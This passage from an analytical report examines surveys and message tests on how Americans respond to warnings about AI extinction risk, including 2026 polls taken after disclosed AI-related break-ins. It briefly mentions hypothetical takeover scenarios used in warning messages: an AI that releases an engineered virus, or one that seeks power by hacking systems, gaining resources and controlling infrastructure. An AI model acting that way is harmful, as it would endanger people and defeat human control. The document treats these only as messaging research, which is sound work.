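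Field thinks some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Teaching skeptics the concepts might help. But people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship. The correlations are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

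### Which message would make you act?

Trippenbach and colleagues focused more on what would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician than on what people believe. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 such questions, so they saw each message three or four times on average. In the simplest version of the method, a message's score is

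(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

A message that always wins scores 1, one that always loses scores −1, and one that wins as often as it loses scores 0. Making people choose between messages has advantages over asking them to rate each one, because many people rate everything highly and some rate more harshly than others.

Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

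The ranking shows only relative appeal. Every question adds one win and one loss, so the scores balance around zero, and some theme has to finish below the others however good they all are. Suppose one respondent would write to a politician after reading any of the 18 messages and another wouldn't after reading any of them. If they rank the messages in the same order, they give identical answers. The test therefore shows that people usually found another message on the screen more compelling than the extinction messages, not that the extinction messages failed to move them.

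Ranking extinction last doesn't necessarily show disbelief. One respondent may rank it last because it sounds like nonsense. Another may think it quite likely but see no use in a petition against it, while a petition about chatbots and children might achieve something. They give the same answer, but the first needs an argument that the risk is real, while the second needs to hear what could be done about it.

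Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can also lower the theme's average a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average would have been zero. Other extinction messages might have done better than the three tested. The themes also overlap. A takeover message about an AI that releases an engineered virus could belong to existential risk, which came last, or to weapons of mass destruction, which did better, especially with older people and Trump voters.

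If a campaigner has room for one message and wants as many Americans as possible to act, this test is still a reason to warn about jobs or children rather than extinction. The test was run nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so the result may be different now.

### Polls after the summer of 2026

For the public, the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were closer to a demonstration than an argument. Americans were gloomy about AI in repeated polls over the following months.

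*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, though accepting that possibility is not the same as being terrified. In early October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put that share at 64%, citing the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

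A speaker who expects most of the American public to laugh at the idea of an AI takeover is probably out of date. In the comments on its 2023 study, the Existential Risk Observatory said that more than 90% of people hadn't mentioned AI or robots when asked, before any warning, to name three possible causes of extinction within a century. It is much easier to say yes to a danger that the pollster names than to think of it yourself, so the two results don't measure the same thing, but they are still far apart.

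It is harder to say whether the incidents caused the concern. The clearest trend comes from Reuters/Ipsos polling reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In September, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March. Only 11% thought the effect was positive.

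A rise of three points is small for polls of this size. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was similar, the margin of error for the change is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 1,277) ≈ 0.04,

or four points either way. August was also too late to serve as a "before", because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in mid-July. Between the two polls, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies wanting a slowdown. People could have been reacting to the hacking, to the resignation or to the sight of AI companies asking to be restrained.

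The polls also don't show that Americans fear takeover in particular. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival and still find the idea of an AI takeover absurd.

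People want milder measures than some of the speakers do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs. Such an audience may agree with a speaker about the danger but reject a call for a complete halt.

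### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from conflating belief, priority and willingness to act. A hypothetical listener's estimate of the chance of extinction might rise from 13.5% to 20.3% after a warning, matching the averages in the 2023 study. That increase of about 50% is large by the standards of persuasion research. But if this person also thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will deprive their children of good jobs, they may well choose the jobs message both before and after the warning. The Observatory would count the warning as a success because the estimate rose, while Trippenbach and colleagues would count it as a failure because the listener still chose the jobs message.

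By the end, 96% of the Harvard audience agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they could agree without giving up any other priority. Maximum difference scaling makes people choose between priorities, so it is a better guide to whether officials will spend money on the problem.

None of these studies reports that anyone did more about AI after hearing a takeover warning. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people what would make them act, but people are poor judges of that. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, most people who said they would sign a petition never did. One reader of the Observatory's summary thought that measuring fear was a mistake, since success would mean giving people "a new nightmare to stress them out". Another suggested asking instead whether society should fund research on making AI safe.

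The studies also had different audiences. Field's participants were the most like the professional skeptics whom speakers most often struggle to persuade, since 43% agreed at the start that the risks are overstated, and Field's study found no significant effect. The largest shifts were among newcomers who had chosen to hear about the subject. Skepticism may not fully explain the difference, because the Harvard event lasted about an hour and Field's texts took only a few minutes. Still, the studies give little reason to think that what works on a curious audience will work equally well on a hostile one.

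### No comparison of pathways

None of these studies compared messages that differed only in whether the AI took over by hacking or by nanotechnology. None compared a message that names a pathway with one that doesn't, or varied the order of the pathways.

The Observatory's ten surveys used different warnings, and the share of people who ranked AI higher afterward ranged from 26% to 64%. With 50 people in each survey, sampling error could account for about 14 points either way, so the choice of warning probably made some difference. But the warnings also differed in speaker, length and medium, and some respondents were American and others Dutch. A video of Musk may do better than a newspaper article for reasons unrelated to how the AI wins.

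According to its comprehension quiz, the Doomsday packet said an AI might seek power by hacking systems, gaining resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure, which are all familiar means. The packet lowered people's opinion of AI and their trust in testing, which could offer some support for using familiar examples. But the study didn't test a version with molecular machines or one that declined to say how an AI would win, and either might have worked just as well.
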